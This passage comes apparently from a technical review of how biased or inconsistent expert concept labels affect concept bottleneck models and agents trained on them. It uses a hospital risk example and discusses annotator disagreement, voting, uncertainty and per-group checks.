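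The policy then affects the data for the next round of training. Suppose the hospital takes 24 readings a day from each monitored patient and one from each patient in routine care. Group B makes up 20% of patients but supplies only 11% of the readings, and the 50 missed patients supply 0.6%. If experts label a random sample of 300 readings, on average about two will come from these missed patients. Even if the experts labelled both correctly, two labels would hardly change the predictor. If infrequent readings also mean that the hospital fails to record some deteriorations, the agent's reward will be higher than it should be.

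This example is invented. No published study appears to have traced how a documented bias in expert labels affects the actions of an agent trained on those labels. The glucose experiment by Raman and colleagues couldn't do so, because a program, rather than experts, computed its concept values from the simulator.

The available evidence covers parts of the problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that a list of concepts reflects cultural and social assumptions, and that concepts defined from medical images of a majority population may fit minority patients less well. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a measurement. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) note early results in which bottleneck models reduced gender bias only marginally, even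 though a list of concepts can leave out facial features and similar clues to gender. They point to leakage, through which the concept values can still carry this information. Their remedies are to pass on only the strongest concepts, remove biased ones, and train the model so that gender is hard to predict from what remains. They report a better balance of fairness and accuracy than earlier methods.

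### When experts mean different things

Experts can also disagree without anyone being careless. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) asked 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital to rate how ill the patient was in the same 60 cases, using a five-point scale. Each case consisted of six values that doctors routinely use, such as heart rate. The consultants' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

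The researchers then trained a separate classifier on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 on 2,600 cases from another intensive-care database. The average agreement between pairs of classifiers was 0.26. Agreement was lower on which patients were ready for discharge (0.17) than on which were close to death (0.27). One consultant's classifier identified the fewest patients who later left intensive care alive, so an agent that used that consultant's idea of "stable" might keep patients there longer.

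Some of this disagreement probably comes from the tiny training sets. With 60 cases and five categories, two models trained on different cases from the same consultant might also disagree. The size of the training sets doesn't explain the disagreement among the consultants themselves. The study didn't examine whether the consultants misjudged some groups of patients more than others.

Disagreement also tends to be concentrated in certain cases. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* compared language models with anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery from written descriptions. The models mostly matched the most common human answer, and the mismatches clustered in cases where the anaesthetists disagreed with each other. For a concept like this, labels that seem wrong in the disputed cases may only show that the definition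 has a vague boundary. An agent that must act differently on either side of that boundary needs a more precise concept.

### Human concepts as a limit on performance

More fundamentally, experts' concepts may be worse than those an agent would find by itself. AlphaZero's network contained useful patterns that nobody could name well, so a bottleneck of named chess concepts would probably have excluded them. More labels can't solve this, because they only improve the prediction of concepts already on the list. A strict bottleneck limits the agent to the experts' understanding of a task, even if that understanding is poor.

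Defenders can reply that a readable agent is worth some lost performance if people can find and correct its faults. Suppose an unrestricted agent normally scores 100 and a readable one scores 95. If a hidden shortcut makes the unrestricted agent score 0 in more than 5% of situations, the readable agent does better on average, provided that people have removed any such shortcut from it. In Pong, the corrected readable agent played the normal game about as well as ordinary deep agents.

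Which side is right depends on the task. In chess, the rules are fixed and thousands of test games are easy to run, so the case for giving up playing strength is weak. In a hospital, a rare failure can be fatal and hard to find by testing, so the ability to inspect decisions is more valuable. But the reply holds only if the people who correct the agent know better than those who labelled its data. If they are the same doctors, they may review a missed patient from group B, see the label "low risk" and agree with it.

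Delfosse and colleagues also warn that a malicious user could use their approach to align agents in a harmful way, though they add that its transparency would help others to identify such misuse. Transparency helps only if someone other than the user can inspect the agent, and even then some changes are hard to see. For example, if a user deletes the concept "the patient is in pain" before training, the finished decision tree will not include pain. An inspector would need the original list of concepts, a record of the deletions and any extra rewards.

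### More annotators and recorded doubt

Having three people label each case triples the labelling cost and works well against random mistakes, but is much less effective against bias. If annotators' errors in the risk example are independent, a majority vote of three reduces the error rate from 5% to 0.7% in group A and from 25% to 16% in group B. The ratio of group B's error rate to group A's therefore rises from 5 to about 22. If all three annotators misjudge the same patients, the vote doesn't correct those errors.

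Voting can also discard useful differences between experts. Sylolypavan and colleagues found that the majority label consistently led to worse models than the best alternatives. Including only the consultants whose labels a model could learn to reproduce well usually worked better. A consultant who follows a simple but mistaken rule would also pass that filter, so the researchers were right to test the results against patient outcomes.

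Recording annotators' doubt helps when they know they are unsure. Accounting for uncertainty also works for machine labels. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates how reliable a language model's concept labels are and uses the estimates in training. Neither approach reveals errors that annotators make confidently, which may include errors caused by bias.

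A system can also allow for the chance that a person's correction is wrong. Suppose the predictor gives "door open" a probability of 10%, and a person who is wrong 20% of the time says the door is open. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining such evidence, raises the probability to 0.1 × 0.8/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%. Setting it to 100% would be far too confident. In a test with bird photographs where 20% of the answers were wrong, the model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* made this allowance and scored 93.7 out of 100 on a measure of how well corrections work. No other model scored above 84.0. However, the allowance lowered another model's score from 83.0 to 75.5.

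A single error rate for everyone would repeat the problem in the risk example. On average, a patient labelled low risk has a 13% chance of being at high risk, but the chance is 8% in group A and 29% in group B.

Experts who can correct only a few concepts should start with those the predictor is least certain about. In Park and colleagues' model with 20% of labels flipped, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised accuracy from 50% to 71%, while correcting five random ones raised it to 56%. With 40% flipped, even ten well-chosen corrections raised accuracy only to 11%, so the labels themselves had to be improved.

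### Residual paths and revised concepts

A residual path can make up for missing or biased concepts. In the risk example, f could learn from reward to monitor patients in group B even when the concept value is low. This would prevent the 25 deteriorations in that group, but the agent would also monitor 120 patients who don't need it. The screen would still show "low risk" for all of them, so staff couldn't tell why the agent had ordered monitoring. The agent would also be treating patients differently because of their group, which a hospital might not accept if it knew.

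Changing the list of concepts deals with the problem more openly. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes a system in which several institutions that have labelled different concepts train one model together. When a new institution brings new concepts, the system adds parts to the existing model instead of starting again. These additions changed between 8% and 61% of the model's parameters, and the model learned faster than one retrained from scratch. The tests used simulated data and chest x-rays, not agents. An agent would also need new experience to learn how to act on an added concept.

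A less obvious risk of revising labels is that it can make the model worse. Penaloza and colleagues updated a trained bottleneck model with new concept labels but no new task labels, and it did worse with labels for all the concepts than with labels for half of them. They suspect that the concept predictor drifted away from the values that the rest of the model had learned to use. Penalizing the predictor for moving too far from its old version largely solved this. For an agent, it is safer to retrain f whenever a concept's definition changes and to recheck the old labels, though rechecking can be expensive.

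### Checking groups and outcomes

Reporting concept error separately for each group is the most direct way to find the fault in the risk example. This requires better labels than the originals, perhaps from a specialist panel or a more thorough examination, because the same experts would mostly repeat their mistakes. It also requires many labels. A random check of 300 patients would include about 60 from group B. If 15 of those labels were wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 37%. Checking 150 patients from each group would give a more precise estimate for group B with the same total number of checks. The project team must also know which groups to compare and have permission to record who belongs to them.

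Outcomes the experts didn't label, such as whether a patient deteriorated, provide a check independent of their judgement. But the agent's actions affect these outcomes. In the example, none of the 310 monitored patients deteriorate, while 45 of the 690 in routine care do. Someone who compared only these figures might conclude the labels were backwards. It makes more sense to compare patients who received the same care. Among those in routine care, 3.8% of group A and 14.7% of group B deteriorate, which reveals the problem.

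Ideally, a hospital would discover mistaken or biased concepts before the agent treats anyone. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records of patients treated under an old one, by giving more weight to cases where the old treatment matches what the new policy would choose. Majumdar, Teversham and Parbhoo (2024), in *Concept-Driven Off Policy Evaluation*, warn that an average estimate can mislead because a policy may help some groups more than others, and those groups are often unknown in advance. Their method compares the policies' choices for each concept value instead of each detailed state, which makes the estimates less variable. It also shows which concepts contribute most to the remaining uncertainty, so people can change or remove them.

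If the labels are biased, this grouping could hide the fault, because the 50 missed patients in group B would count as low risk in the evaluation too. The hospital would have to break down the results by group as well as by concept. It would also need enough records of group B patients who received each kind of care, which may be scarce if earlier doctors overlooked the same patients.
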